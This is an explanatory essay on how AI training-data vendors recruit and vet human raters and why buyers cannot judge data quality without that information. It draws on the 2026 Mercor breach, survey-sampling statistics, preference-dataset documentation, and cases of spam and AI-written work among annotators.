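In March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. The code collected passwords and access keys from computers that installed it. Mercor was among the victims. Its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected workers, states that an intruder had access to some of the company's systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded personal data. According to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks cyberattacks, Mercor was the first organisation to admit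 publicly that the campaign had hit it.

An extortion gang, Lapsus$, then claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) breaks this down using court filings and the hackers' claims: 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. If these figures are right, nearly three-quarters of the data came from recruiting and vetting workers, and the thieves may have learned more about Mercor's workforce than its clients ever knew.

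The clients worried more about their own secrets. The Next Web, citing a WIRED investigation, reported that the breach may have exposed how several labs select data, instruct annotators and plan their training. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, said that reports of exposed client datasets and projects were unconfirmed.

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running, and Anthropic declined to comment. Meta later ended the relationship after a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*.

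In June, Mercor (2026) published the results of an investigation it had conducted with help from outside security firms. It described the effect on customer information as "very limited" because many customers work on their own platforms. Other customers may have had material on Mercor's systems. Mercor shared the findings about each customer with that customer, so the public cannot check the overall claim.

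Mercor also wrote that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it over the previous few months. This is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure, unless Mercor no longer counted Meta as a frontier lab. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* names two newer labs among Mercor's top customers, but not Meta. Even without Meta, Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70 per cent higher than in all of 2025. The remaining labs may have been reassured by what Mercor told them, or they may have had nowhere else to get the same experts quickly.

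Workers began suing within days. Lisa Gill of Hawaii filed a class action on 1 April claiming that weak security exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud. Later that month the Wall Street Journal counted at least seven such suits. Bindley (2026), in *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*, reported that the exposed material allegedly included recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers.

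Mercor says the breach affected sensitive information about only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. Both sides could be right about the numbers, since 40,000 is 0.8 per cent of five million. But 40,000 is also more than the roughly 30,000 people who work on Mercor's platform in a week.

Some of the claims concern Mercor's ordinary business. Workers allege that it shared data from monitoring their computers with clients, used their recorded interviews to train AI models, and trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. One suit also alleges that Mercor broke federal rules by sharing background checks with partners. Mercor told the Journal that it strongly disputes "the speculative claims in these lawsuits". If the monitoring claim is true, some clients could see the work more closely than the workers realised. A developer may also have trained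 on documents it had no right to use and could not easily recognise, if the claim about other companies' material is true.

*Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, a law firm that is suing Mercor, emphasises how much sensitive data the company had gathered in one place. That included clients' secrets, because several labs that hid their plans from one another had shared parts of them with Mercor. Code names and confidentiality agreements can stop workers from talking, but they offer little protection against an intruder who has the vendor's passwords.

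### When secrecy is justified

A specialist vendor may control quality better than a developer could, because it sees the same people on many projects and can learn who becomes careless on long tasks. Foody points out that the United States alone has more than 800 occupations, each with kinds of work on which nobody has yet evaluated the models. He has a service to sell, but a developer would struggle to find competent reviewers for all those occupations. This is a good reason to let a vendor check the work, but it does not explain why the vendor should withhold the results from the buyer.

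Workers' privacy is a stronger reason for secrecy, but a developer rarely needs a worker's name or face. The vendor can replace the name with a code and still report the worker's field, qualifications and country, and which items they labelled. The developer could then see how many people produced its data.

Codes do not always hide workers' identities, however. Among forty organic chemists, only one may have trained in Norway, and that detail could identify them. A vendor should therefore publish figures only for larger groups, but it could give a buyer more detail under a contract that forbids the buyer to identify anyone. The breach is a reason not to give the buyer identity documents or interview videos, because every extra copy could also be stolen.

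The risk of copying justifies keeping instructions, rubrics and gold questions from the public. It is a weaker reason to keep them from the buyer, who can sign a confidentiality agreement just as the workers do. A vendor that fears losing its workers to a client can withhold their contact details or have the client agree not to hire them. It can take these precautions and still disclose how many labels its reviewers changed and whether a subcontractor recruited the workers.

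A vendor has good reason to hide from a buyer what it does for the buyer's competitors. But the buyer may need to know about the workers' experience, because a chemist who spent six months applying another lab's rules may still follow them out of habit. The vendor could disclose that the chemist has done similar work without naming the lab or revealing its rules, but the buyer would still not know which habits to look for.

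## What cannot be judged when recruitment is unknown?

Unless the vendor explains how it recruited its workers, a buyer who can read every rating in a dataset still cannot judge whom the workers represent, whether they knew enough for the task, or how many of them there were. If the dataset contains recorded faces or voices, the buyer also cannot judge whether the people recorded agreed to take part.

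Survey researchers have worked on most of these problems for decades. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, apply findings from this work to training data, because rating a chatbot's answers is much like filling in a questionnaire. A pollster wants to know what share of a population holds a view, while a developer wants a model that predicts labels for new items, but both need accurate answers from the right people.

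### Whose judgement does the buyer need?

Which workers are suitable depends on the task. If a chemist is picking the answer with the correct molar mass, the buyer only needs to know that she is competent, not whom she represents. When she picks the more helpful of two correct answers, she is giving an opinion, and the buyer also needs to know whether the chatbot's users would share it.

If two groups of people have different preferences, their average rating depends on how many of each the vendor recruited. More ratings from the same mix of people would not correct a wrong average. Yet developers commonly treat raters as interchangeable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training on preference data, they assume that people prefer one answer to another with some fixed probability, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains. They therefore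 treat disagreement between raters as noise that more ratings will average out.

Recruitment causes selection bias when the same characteristic makes people more likely to take the job and more likely to give a particular label. Eckman and colleagues imagine a keen cyclist who resents cars parked in bike lanes. She may be more willing than most people to label pictures of possible violations, and more likely to see a violation in them.

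The developer also has to decide which population it has in mind, such as the people who use the chatbot or everyone it affects. A vendor without instructions on this will probably recruit whoever is cheapest and quickest to find.

Competence can be just as hard to judge from outside. One dataset builder told Zhao and colleagues that people from the local culture labelled building styles much better than outsiders did. Another struggled to find medical experts to label radiology data, even at $75 or $100 an hour. A vendor with the same trouble could use medical students instead, and a buyer who cannot read the scans could not easily tell. Even when a worker's file lists the right degree, the person who holds that degree may have rented the account to someone else.

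### How a small bias can outweigh 10,000 ratings

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out exactly how much damage a skewed group of respondents does to an average. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that the difference between the average in the data and the true average in the population is

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population that is in the data, and σ is the standard deviation of the whole population's answers, which measures how much people's answers differ. The Greek letter ρ (rho) is the correlation, across the whole population, between people's answers and a variable that is 1 for people in the data and 0 for everyone else. If people with one opinion are more likely to end up in the data, ρ is not zero.

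The formula holds regardless of how people got into the data. The error equals the covariance between the ones and zeros and the answers, divided by f. That covariance is the correlation between the two multiplied by their standard deviations, which are √(f(1 − f)) for the ones and zeros and σ for the answers. Dividing by f gives the formula.

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and its developer wants to know what share prefer a cautious answer about medicines to a blunt one. The true share is half, which makes σ 0.5. The vendor recruits 10,000 of these users as raters, so f is 0.01 and the square root of (1 − f)/f is about 9.95. If ρ is 0.01, the error is 0.01 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 5 percentage points, and the developer sees about 55 per cent in favour of caution.

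A random sample of 100 people would typically be off by about the same amount, because its standard error is 0.5 / √100, or 5 points. The 10,000 ratings are therefore only about as accurate as 100 ratings from randomly chosen people. But a developer who treated them as a random sample would calculate a margin of error of one point and conclude that the true figure lay between 54 and 56 per cent.

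In this example, a correlation of 0.01 means that 11 in every 1,000 users who like caution became raters, compared with 9 in every 1,000 of the others. A vendor could easily cause such a small difference by advertising on one website instead of another. Recruiting 20,000 raters with the same correlation would reduce the error only to 3.5 points, which is about the error of a random sample of 200 people. Meng warns that more data of this kind makes us more confident in a wrong answer.

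He found a correlation of about half this size, −0.005, in a large survey before the 2016 American presidential election, where Donald Trump's voters were slightly less likely to report their choice. With a correlation of that size, 2.3 million responses would be about as accurate as 400 from a random sample.

### Why the ratings do not reveal the bias

Nobody can calculate ρ from the ratings alone, because the correlation requires data on people outside the dataset as well as those in it. Meng also argues that no method could find ρ from the dataset alone, because it would also give the error, and anyone could then correct a biased sample without knowing anything about how people came to be in it.

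A researcher needs the true answer from another source to find ρ. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compares three online surveys with the US government's count of Covid-19 vaccine doses given to adults. One survey recruited about 250,000 people a week through Facebook. In April 2021 it was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people, and by May it overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points. Another survey, of about 1,000 people, was off by only 4 points in May. It had recruited by post and provided internet access to those who lacked it.

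Because the surveys had published their recruitment and weighting methods, Bradley and colleagues could also explain part of the error. People without a college degree were less likely to have been vaccinated, and the Facebook survey had too few of them and did not adjust for education. A buyer could not work out even this much about a dataset whose vendor does not disclose these methods. The buyer also could not check the dataset against official figures, because no government counts how many people prefer a cautious chatbot.

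*Big data, big problems* (2021) objects that ρ in Meng's formula is useful only for estimating population averages and misses measurement errors, such as those caused by people misunderstanding a question. A developer usually wants a model rather than an average, so raters whose preference for caution is 5 points too high will not necessarily make the chatbot 5 points too cautious.

### Many labels from few people

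Ten people who make 500 judgements each produce as many rows as a hundred people who make 50 each. The ten people's rows contain less information, because each person has habits, such as liking long answers, that carry over from one question to the next.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of labels per worker and r is the correlation between labels from the same worker. Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the number of labels from separate people that would be equally informative.

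Suppose r is 0.05. With a hundred workers, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45, so the 5,000 labels carry about as much information as 1,450 independent ones. With ten workers, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.05, or 25.95, and the equivalent number falls to about 190. Collecting more labels from the same ten workers would hardly help, because that number can never exceed 200 (10 / 0.05).

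Real datasets differ at least this much. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents Community Alignment, an open preference dataset from Meta, and compares it with HH, an older one from Anthropic. Community Alignment has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators, or about 65 each. HH has 169,352 from 115 annotators, or nearly 1,500 each. If r were 0.05 in both and every annotator had done an equal share, Community Alignment would be worth about 56,000 comparisons from separate people and HH about 2,300. But 28 people made most of the comparisons in HH, and if they had made all of them, HH would be worth only about 560.

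The true value of r depends on what the developer wants to learn. It should be close to zero for the molar mass of water, on which competent chemists hardly differ, and higher for matters of taste. A buyer can estimate r if every row has a code for the worker who made it, even an anonymous one, but HH has no such codes.

### Do people from different backgrounds label differently?

Recruitment matters more if the people a vendor might have hired would have given different answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this across countries before they built Community Alignment. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching each country's adults by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as a request for a funny wedding toast, and chose among four replies to each. The researchers had selected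 three of the replies to express different values, and the fourth was the default reply from Meta's Llama 3.3.

Americans chose the default reply 61 per cent of the time, Italians 53, the French 51, Brazilians 45 and Indians 35. A developer that moved its rating work from the United States to India might therefore conclude that its model had become much less popular. Some of the gap may come from translation, since most participants outside the United States did not read the replies in English.

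Nationality made little difference to the values themselves. The researchers scored people's choices on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from concern with security to concern with self-expression. People varied widely within each country, but the spread was similar in all five countries. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the requests were too mundane to bring out the differences that surveys find on topics such as religion and abortion.

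*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulation to examine what happens to a model when its raters are unrepresentative. The researchers took 3,000 tweets that real people had rated as offensive or not. They invented a population in which half the people were more lenient than the original raters and half were stricter. Then they trained language models on labels from a balanced group and from groups with two or three lenient raters for each strict one.

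The models were about equally accurate at deciding whether a tweet was offensive. But the models trained on labels from too many lenient raters gave worse estimates of how many people would find it offensive, and the error grew as the difference between the two groups increased.

Suppose a population is half lenient and half strict, and 50 per cent of lenient people and 90 per cent of strict people object to a tweet. Overall, 70 per cent of the population objects, but in a group with three lenient raters for each strict one, only 60 per cent do. A model trained on that group's labels would still label the tweet offensive, but it would underestimate how many people object. The label changes only for tweets that divide people almost evenly. If 55 per cent of the population objects and the gap between lenient and strict people is still 40 points, only 45 per cent of the skewed group objects,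 so the model would label the tweet inoffensive.

The researchers could repair the damage by counting strict raters' labels twice where there were half as many of them, but this requires knowing who the strict raters are. The repair did not work for hate speech, which was rare in the tweets and which the skewed groups sometimes estimated better than the balanced group did. It was more promising on the tweets that the original raters had disagreed about. Because the researchers invented the two groups, the simulation shows how a difference between raters would affect a model, but not how large such differences are in practice.

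Older evidence also indicates that labels vary with who the workers are. Eckman and colleagues (2024) cite studies in which age and education influenced whether workers saw a Wikipedia comment as an attack, conservative workers flagged less anti-Black language, and Americans were more likely than Indians to see a bird in an ambiguous picture. The Wikipedia study and one other also trained models on labels from different groups, such as men and women, and the models made different predictions.

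Other researchers have found little connection between annotators' characteristics and their labels. Biester and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender across NLP Tasks* (2022), compared men's and women's labels in four datasets and mostly found no significant differences. Hu and Collier, in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024), found that demographic and similar characteristics explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in labels in existing datasets on subjective questions.

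Knowing the demographic characteristics of a whole group of workers can matter a great deal if the vendor recruits from only one part of the population, even when those characteristics are nearly useless for predicting what one worker will say. Suppose 60 per cent of younger people and 40 per cent of older people prefer the cautious answer, and the population is half young and half old. Age explains only 4 per cent of the variation, because most of the disagreement is among people of the same age. But a vendor that recruited only young people would report that 60 per cent prefer the cautious answer, when the figure for the population is 50 per cent.

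It is also worth knowing how consistent the raters were. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

Even the right mix of people cannot express a preference for an answer they are not shown. When telling a chatbot about a bereavement, some users would like a religious reply and others a secular one. Zhang and colleagues found that when a model wrote four replies independently, 60 to 80 per cent of the sets contained no reply that favoured traditional values or none that favoured security.

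They then trained models on such sets, using another model to simulate a rater who always favoured traditional values. With one common training method, a small Llama model's replies beat those of the untrained version on this measure only 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance. When they asked for four deliberately different replies instead, the figure rose to 81 per cent. A buyer who wants to know what the raters would have liked therefore needs to see the rejected answers as well as the raters' details.

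### What a well-documented dataset leaves out

Community Alignment is one of the better-documented preference datasets. Meta asked a vendor to recruit people who matched each country's generative AI users in age, gender, education and ethnicity. Zhang and colleagues describe the results at length, including where the recruits did not match.

| Stage | What they report | What they do not report |
|---|---|---|
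| Vendor | A data-labelling platform that paid $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education | Its name, and whether it used subcontractors |
| Finding people | The characteristics they wanted, and the dates of two rounds of collection in 2025 | Where the vendor advertised, how many people it invited and how many of them took part |
| Screening | Some English for everyone, and native speakers of the local language outside India | The tests, and how many people failed them |
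| Workers | Country, age, gender, ethnicity, education and political leaning | Occupation, and how the vendor checked these details |
| Workload | A median of 26 conversations per person and a maximum of 249 | |
| Removal | More than 350 people who failed several checks | Their countries, ages and education |

All the annotators needed English, because the instructions were in English and the vendor's auditors read the annotators' explanations in English. The Hindi ratings therefore come only from people who know some English, and Zhang and colleagues warn that they may not represent places where nobody speaks it. Without these details, someone reading the Hindi conversations would be unlikely to guess that the annotators all knew English.

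Annotators over 55 often needed help with the software by video call, which delayed their work or left it unfinished. In India, 69 per cent of the annotators were men. More than three-quarters of the Americans had at least a degree or similar qualification, and 33 per cent leaned left while 17 per cent leaned right. The researchers also offer a smaller set of 2,215 annotators, selected to balance age, gender and ethnicity. They could not balance education and did not try to balance politics.

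According to Zhang and colleagues, the vendor could usually invite the right mix of people, but some groups were less likely to take part. Without the number of invitations, a user of the data cannot tell whether nine in ten people accepted or one in fifty. The lower rate would leave much more room for those who accepted to differ from those who did not, even if they were the same age.

The removals may also have included annotators who rated carefully but wrote poor English, because one of the checks graded their written explanations as high, medium or low in quality. A breakdown of the 350 by country and education would help show whether this happened.

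### Did raters teach chatbots to "delve"?

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the word "delve" became much more common in scientific abstracts, and many readers began to treat it as a sign of AI writing. In April 2024, Alex Hern suggested in the Guardian that ChatGPT picked up the word from the people who had rated its answers. He argued that "delve" is common in Nigerian business English and that AI companies use low-paid English-speaking workers in Africa.

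For this to be true, Africans must have done a large share of the rating. They must also have liked answers with "delve" more than other raters would have, and the training must have passed their taste on to the model.

Little is known about who rated ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI reported the nationalities of workers behind InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, and Eckman and colleagues note that 22 per cent were Filipino and 22 per cent Bangladeshi. OpenAI published no such breakdown for ChatGPT. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that Kenyans had worked for OpenAI through the vendor Sama, but they had labelled violent and sexual text for a safety filter, a different job from choosing between a chatbot's answers.

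There is better evidence that raters can affect a model's vocabulary. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2025), Juzek and Ward identified 21 words that scientists probably began to overuse because of chatbots. They found no evidence that the models' design or initial training text was responsible. Their tests of models were consistent with human feedback playing a role, but people in their online experiment seemed to react differently to "delve" than to the other words. In a later study that year, they simulated the rating process and found that participants systematically preferred texts containing certain overused words.

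This makes it plausible that raters are to blame, but it doesn't show that African raters in particular are. Raters everywhere may think such words sound educated. An experiment could show people in Lagos, Manila and Chicago the same pairs of texts, with the texts in each pair differing by only one word. If the people in Lagos liked "delve" no more than the others did, Hern's explanation would be much weaker. If they liked it more, the explanation would still depend on how many Nigerians had rated ChatGPT's answers.

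Only OpenAI and its vendors are likely to have that figure. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, evidently thinks the choice of raters matters. In March 2023 he said the bias he was "most nervous about" was that of the human raters, a remark Eckman (2025) quotes in a talk. A table of raters by country could disprove Hern's claim but would not confirm it.

### Face scans for a $5 gift card

When a dataset consists of recordings, the recruiter's conduct also determines whether people gave meaningful consent. In October 2019 the New York Daily News reported that a contractor for Google had offered Black people $5 gift cards for scans of their faces. Google wanted its new Pixel 4 phone to recognise people of every skin colour. Kahn (2019), in *Why Did Google Offer Black People $5 to Harvest Their Faces?*, found it ironic that the company had got into trouble while collecting data to correct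 the bias of earlier datasets.

The recruiters worked for Randstad, a staffing firm. Some said they called the scan a "selfie game" or a survey and pressed people to sign a consent form without reading it, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Randstad allegedly instructs workers to target people of color* (2019). One former contractor said they had orders to approach homeless people, who would be least likely to talk to the media.

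Google told The Verge (2019) that it had hired contractors through Randstad for this research, suspended the programme and opened an investigation, but it would not confirm individual allegations. The programme therefore certainly existed, but the claims of deception rest on the contractors' accounts. These accounts are more believable because several contractors spoke to the newspaper and some described their own misconduct.

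It is less clear who gave the orders. The extract says that Google managers directed the contractors to look for people with darker skin. But The New York Times' *Atlanta Asks Google Whether It Targeted Black Homeless People* reports that no Google manager was present when Randstad gave the order to focus on homeless people in Atlanta, according to the person who described the order. Both accounts could be accurate. Google may have asked for darker faces and left Randstad to find them, in which case Randstad would have chosen people who needed $5.

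Google would not have learned any of this from the recordings. The Next Web's *Google exploited homeless black people to develop the Pixel 4’s facial recognition* (2019) describes them as videos that people took of themselves. An engineer could see from these videos whether the lighting was good and whether the dataset had enough dark-skinned faces, but not what the recruiter had said beforehand. Even a signed consent form for every face would not have shown what people understood if they had signed without reading. Google would have had to watch the recruiters at work or speak to the people afterwards, and someone without an address may be impossible to find again.

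## What cannot be judged when quality control is unknown?

Even well-chosen workers make mistakes, and vendors usually correct or remove some of these before delivery. A buyer who doesn't know how the vendor did this cannot tell how far to trust the remaining labels or which kinds of item are missing.

### What each check does to the data

In the chemistry order, the vendor might use any of these checks.

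| Check | What it does to the data | What the delivered file usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches workers to treat doubtful cases alike | Which labels date from before the training, and which rule workers learned |
| Gold questions | Keep out workers who miss too many known answers | The questions, the pass mark and each worker's score |
| Review | Replaces some workers' labels with a reviewer's | Which labels changed, and what they were before |
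| Adjudication | Has another person choose a label when workers disagree | Which items the workers disagreed on |
| Removal of workers | Takes people off the project, and sometimes their labels out of the data | Who left and why, and whether their earlier labels stayed in |
| Discarding of items | Deletes items or answers that the vendor considers bad | How many are gone, and how they differed from the rest |

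A few extra columns could hold much of this, but buyers normally receive one final label per item.

Knowing that a vendor uses a check helps little without the details. Suppose again that a careful chemist gets 95 per cent of answers right and one who skims gets 75 per cent. If the vendor requires eight right answers on ten gold questions, the careful chemist has a 99 per cent chance of passing and the skimmer has a 53 per cent chance. If it requires nine, the chances are 91 and 24 per cent. A vendor using either pass mark could truthfully tell the buyer that all its workers had passed a test.

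A strict vendor may have to remove many workers. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compares how well people and language models work out whether "they" means one person or several, disregarded 23 of its 41 crowdworkers. The researchers had to pay all 41, so the cost of 100 usable examples rose from $41 to $93, compared with $69 for local students. A vendor that earns a fixed price per delivered item would bear such losses itself, which gives it a reason to keep doubtful workers' labels. A buyer who received only the remaining 18 people's work would not know that more than half of the crowdworkers had been excluded.

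### Perfect agreement by discarding a third of the items

Suppose two chemists judge whether a chatbot's replies are correct, answering yes or no. Each is right on 80 per cent of the items, and a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more or less likely. They are both right on 64 per cent of the items (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2). Because there are only two possible answers, they agree whenever they are both right or both wrong, which is 68 per cent of the time.

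If the vendor delivers only the items on which the two annotators agree, 94 per cent of the labels are right (64 / 68). The buyer gets 680 of every 1,000 items, about 40 of them wrong. Agreement in the delivered file is 100 per cent, but Cohen's kappa on the full set would have been 0.36, assuming that half the right answers are yes.

The vendor has an honest reason to discard the items on which the chemists disagree, since the remaining labels are more accurate than either chemist's alone. But the discarded third is unlikely to resemble the rest. Suppose that half the items are easy and half are hard, and that each chemist is right on 95 per cent of the easy ones and 65 per cent of the hard ones. Each is still right on 80 per cent overall. They now disagree on 9.5 per cent of the easy items and 45.5 per cent of the hard ones, so 83 per cent of the discarded items are hard. Hard items make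 up only 38 per cent of the delivered file, and nearly a quarter of their labels are wrong. A developer that trains on the file gets fewer hard examples, which are probably the ones its model needs most. If it tests the model on the file, the results will overstate the model's accuracy.

The vendor could instead ask a third, equally accurate chemist to settle the disagreements. That keeps all 1,000 items, and 90 per cent of the labels are right. But the file mixes 680 labels that are 94 per cent accurate with 320 that are 80 per cent accurate, and the buyer can't tell which are which unless the vendor marks them.

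Agreement can also be perfect because the chemists share a habit, such as trusting long replies. If they all make the same mistakes, the vendor discards nothing and 20 per cent of the labels are wrong. The buyer could tell this file from the earlier one if it knew how often the chemists had agreed before the vendor discarded anything. Low agreement at that stage would mean the vendor had discarded many items, while very high agreement on a hard task would be a reason to suspect a shared habit.

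### Does a second look improve the labels?

Buyers can seldom find out what a vendor's reviewers contribute, because they never see the work before it is reviewed. *Quality Assured* obtained this earlier work by placing orders with four annotation companies through a software firm that handles many such projects. The firm exported every annotation before the reviewers changed anything. The orders were meant to look ordinary, so that the companies would not try harder than usual.

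Workers outlined surgical instruments in frames from keyhole surgery videos. The companies assigned 216 annotators and 34 reviewers, while another 708 people did the same work on Mechanical Turk without reviewers. The study collected 57,648 annotated images in all.

The researchers wrote three versions of the instructions, with 168, 446, and 961 words. The longest also had many example pictures. Each annotator saw only one version. For the main comparison, every provider annotated the same 234 frames four times with each version. At the companies, a reviewer then checked every image and changed whatever seemed wrong.

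One measure of quality was the Dice score, which is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. A perfect match scores 1. With the two longer versions of the instructions, review left the median score unchanged at two companies and raised it by less than 2 per cent at the others. The researchers also counted images with severe errors, in which the annotator had missed an instrument or marked one that wasn't there. The table gives the percentage of such images before and after review.

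| Company | Shortest instructions | Longer text | Longest text with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 → 17 | 20 → 20 | 10 → 10 |
| 2 | 22 → 28 | 19 → 13 | 14 → 11 |
| 3 | 21 → 19 | 25 → 17 | 16 → 12 |
| 4 | 18 → 17 | 12 → 12 | 9 → 9 |

Review improved the annotations in some cases, most of all at Company 3, but made them worse at Company 2 when the reviewers had only the shortest instructions. Better instructions helped more than review did. At Company 4, annotators with the longest instructions made half as many severe errors as those with the shortest, and review made almost no difference with any version of the instructions.

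How much reviewers corrected was a poor indicator of quality. Company 1's reviewers changed about one image in three and Company 4's about one in ten, yet with the two longer versions Company 4 delivered clearly better work. Company 4's annotators may have left less to correct. More expensive companies did not have better reviewers.

In a further round, each company annotated 4,050 frames twice. Reviewers were more likely to improve the annotations of images in which instruments were too dark, crossed each other or were partly hidden, so a second look at such images is worth paying for.

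The experiment may understate how much review helps on a normal project. The researchers did not answer questions about the instructions, so that they would treat the companies equally, but reviewers can often ask the client about a doubtful case. Outlining an instrument is also a different task from judging a legal memo, so the results may not apply to that kind of work. Still, a buyer has little reason to assume that data are good just because someone checked every item.

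The companies were also well worth hiring because they delivered no spam, meaning deliberately poor work done only for the money. About 20 per cent of the images from Mechanical Turk were spam. The companies also charged between a quarter and four-fifths of the Mechanical Turk price for the same images.

### Spam in a project for Google

Managed vendors can also let spam through. Soon after Meta bought its stake in Scale AI, Inc. magazine reported on internal documents about Bulba Experts, a Scale project that was supposed to have specialists train Google's AI. According to Landymore's summary of the report, *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contributors flooded the project between March 2023 and April 2024 with what the documents called spam, including gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes".

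Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers got paid because Scale had too few people to catch them. Some of those it caught came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's location. A former manager who reviewed submissions said that clients asked for people with certain degrees but nobody verified the degrees. The manager also recalled a time when Scale assigned 800 spammers to the team at once.

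Scale's countermeasures were crude. In memos, it told staff to reject or remove contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Such a rule removes careful workers along with careless ones, so it changes whose judgement the data reflect. Scale also advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect chatbot-written text.

A Scale spokesperson said that the article was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before delivery. Both accounts could be true, because the documents concern what contributors submitted and Scale's answer concerns what Google received. But the amount of spam Google received depends on how much contributors submitted. Suppose Scale's filters caught nine in ten spam answers and never removed a good one. About 0.5 per cent of the delivered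 answers would be spam if 5 per cent of submissions were, and about 4 per cent if 30 per cent were. Google would have needed to know how much Scale had removed to tell which figure was closer.

Scale kept records on individual workers but failed to keep them private. In June 2025 Business Insider reviewed 85 of the company's Google Docs, which anyone with the link could open. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports that they contained confidential instructions for Google's chatbot Bard, material from Meta and xAI projects, and spreadsheets that listed workers' private email addresses beside labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating". One file was titled "Good and Bad Folks". Scale said it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing its documents publicly.

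A client with these labels and a worker code on every row could have rechecked everything a "cheating" worker had done. But the client would have had to treat the labels with caution, because other files named contractors whom Scale had "mistakenly banned", and strangers could edit some of the documents.

### How much of the work comes from chatbots?

The chatbot-written answers in Bulba Experts date from the first year or so after ChatGPT's release. A well-known 2023 study estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model when asked to summarise a text.

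More recent figures vary widely between recruitment sites. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, and recorded what people typed, copied and pasted. They flagged anyone who both copied text out of the survey and pasted other text in, pasted something for every open question, or admitted to using AI. They flagged 8 per cent of participants on Prolific, a site popular with academics, and 83.7 per cent on Mechanical Turk.

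Each group had only about 50 people, so the Prolific figure represents four people, and the true rate could be several times lower or twice as high. Some Mechanical Turk workers who admitted to using AI may have been ticking boxes at random. But the gap is too wide to be explained by chance. Everyone in both groups had an approval rate above 98 per cent on their site, which evidently did not guarantee honest work on Mechanical Turk.

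The flagged answers also differed in content. When asked how drone operators should treat their data, 11 per cent of the flagged participants wanted it deleted, compared with 30 per cent of the others. A developer that wanted to know what people think about privacy would have been misled.

Some obvious precautions worked badly. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5 per cent of participants still used AI. About another 29 per cent gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. Looking for suspiciously fast work did not help either. The flagged participants took a median of about ten minutes, compared with about six for the others, although a gap of that size could be due to chance.

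Researchers also differ in what they do once they suspect AI use. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Forty-four of those had noticed AI-written answers in their data. Of these, 25 had excluded such answers, 12 had kept them with a warning label, and six had kept them without special treatment. (Some had done more than one of these.) Two datasets with the same share of AI-written submissions could therefore end up quite different, and only someone with the process record could tell why.

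These figures do not transfer directly to data vendors. A survey participant who earns $1.25 has little to lose, whereas a professional on a vendor's project may depend on the income and has signed a contract that forbids using AI. The evidence about vendors' workers consists of individual cases. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. One said that "tons" of contractors had been caught, and another admitted to having used AI and shared what looked like a dismissal letter. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said it removes people from a project as soon as it confirms that they used AI. According to Futurism, a Mercor spokeswoman also told the Wall Street Journal that some contractors had used AI to rate AI output.

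The documents that Cox obtained forbid reviewers to use AI detectors, on the grounds that they are unreliable. Reviewers must judge the overall pattern instead, and must not tell workers what raised suspicion, because that would make cheating easier to hide. These rules are sensible but leave a lot to each reviewer's judgement. Even a complete list of dismissals would omit workers who cheated undetected and might include honest workers who write like a chatbot. A buyer would also need to know whether the vendor had withdrawn the work a dismissed worker had already submitted.

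AI use can make data look more reliable than they are. Two chemists who ask the same chatbot which answer is better will usually make the same choice, even when the chatbot is wrong. The vendor then records high agreement, although neither chemist judged the answers.

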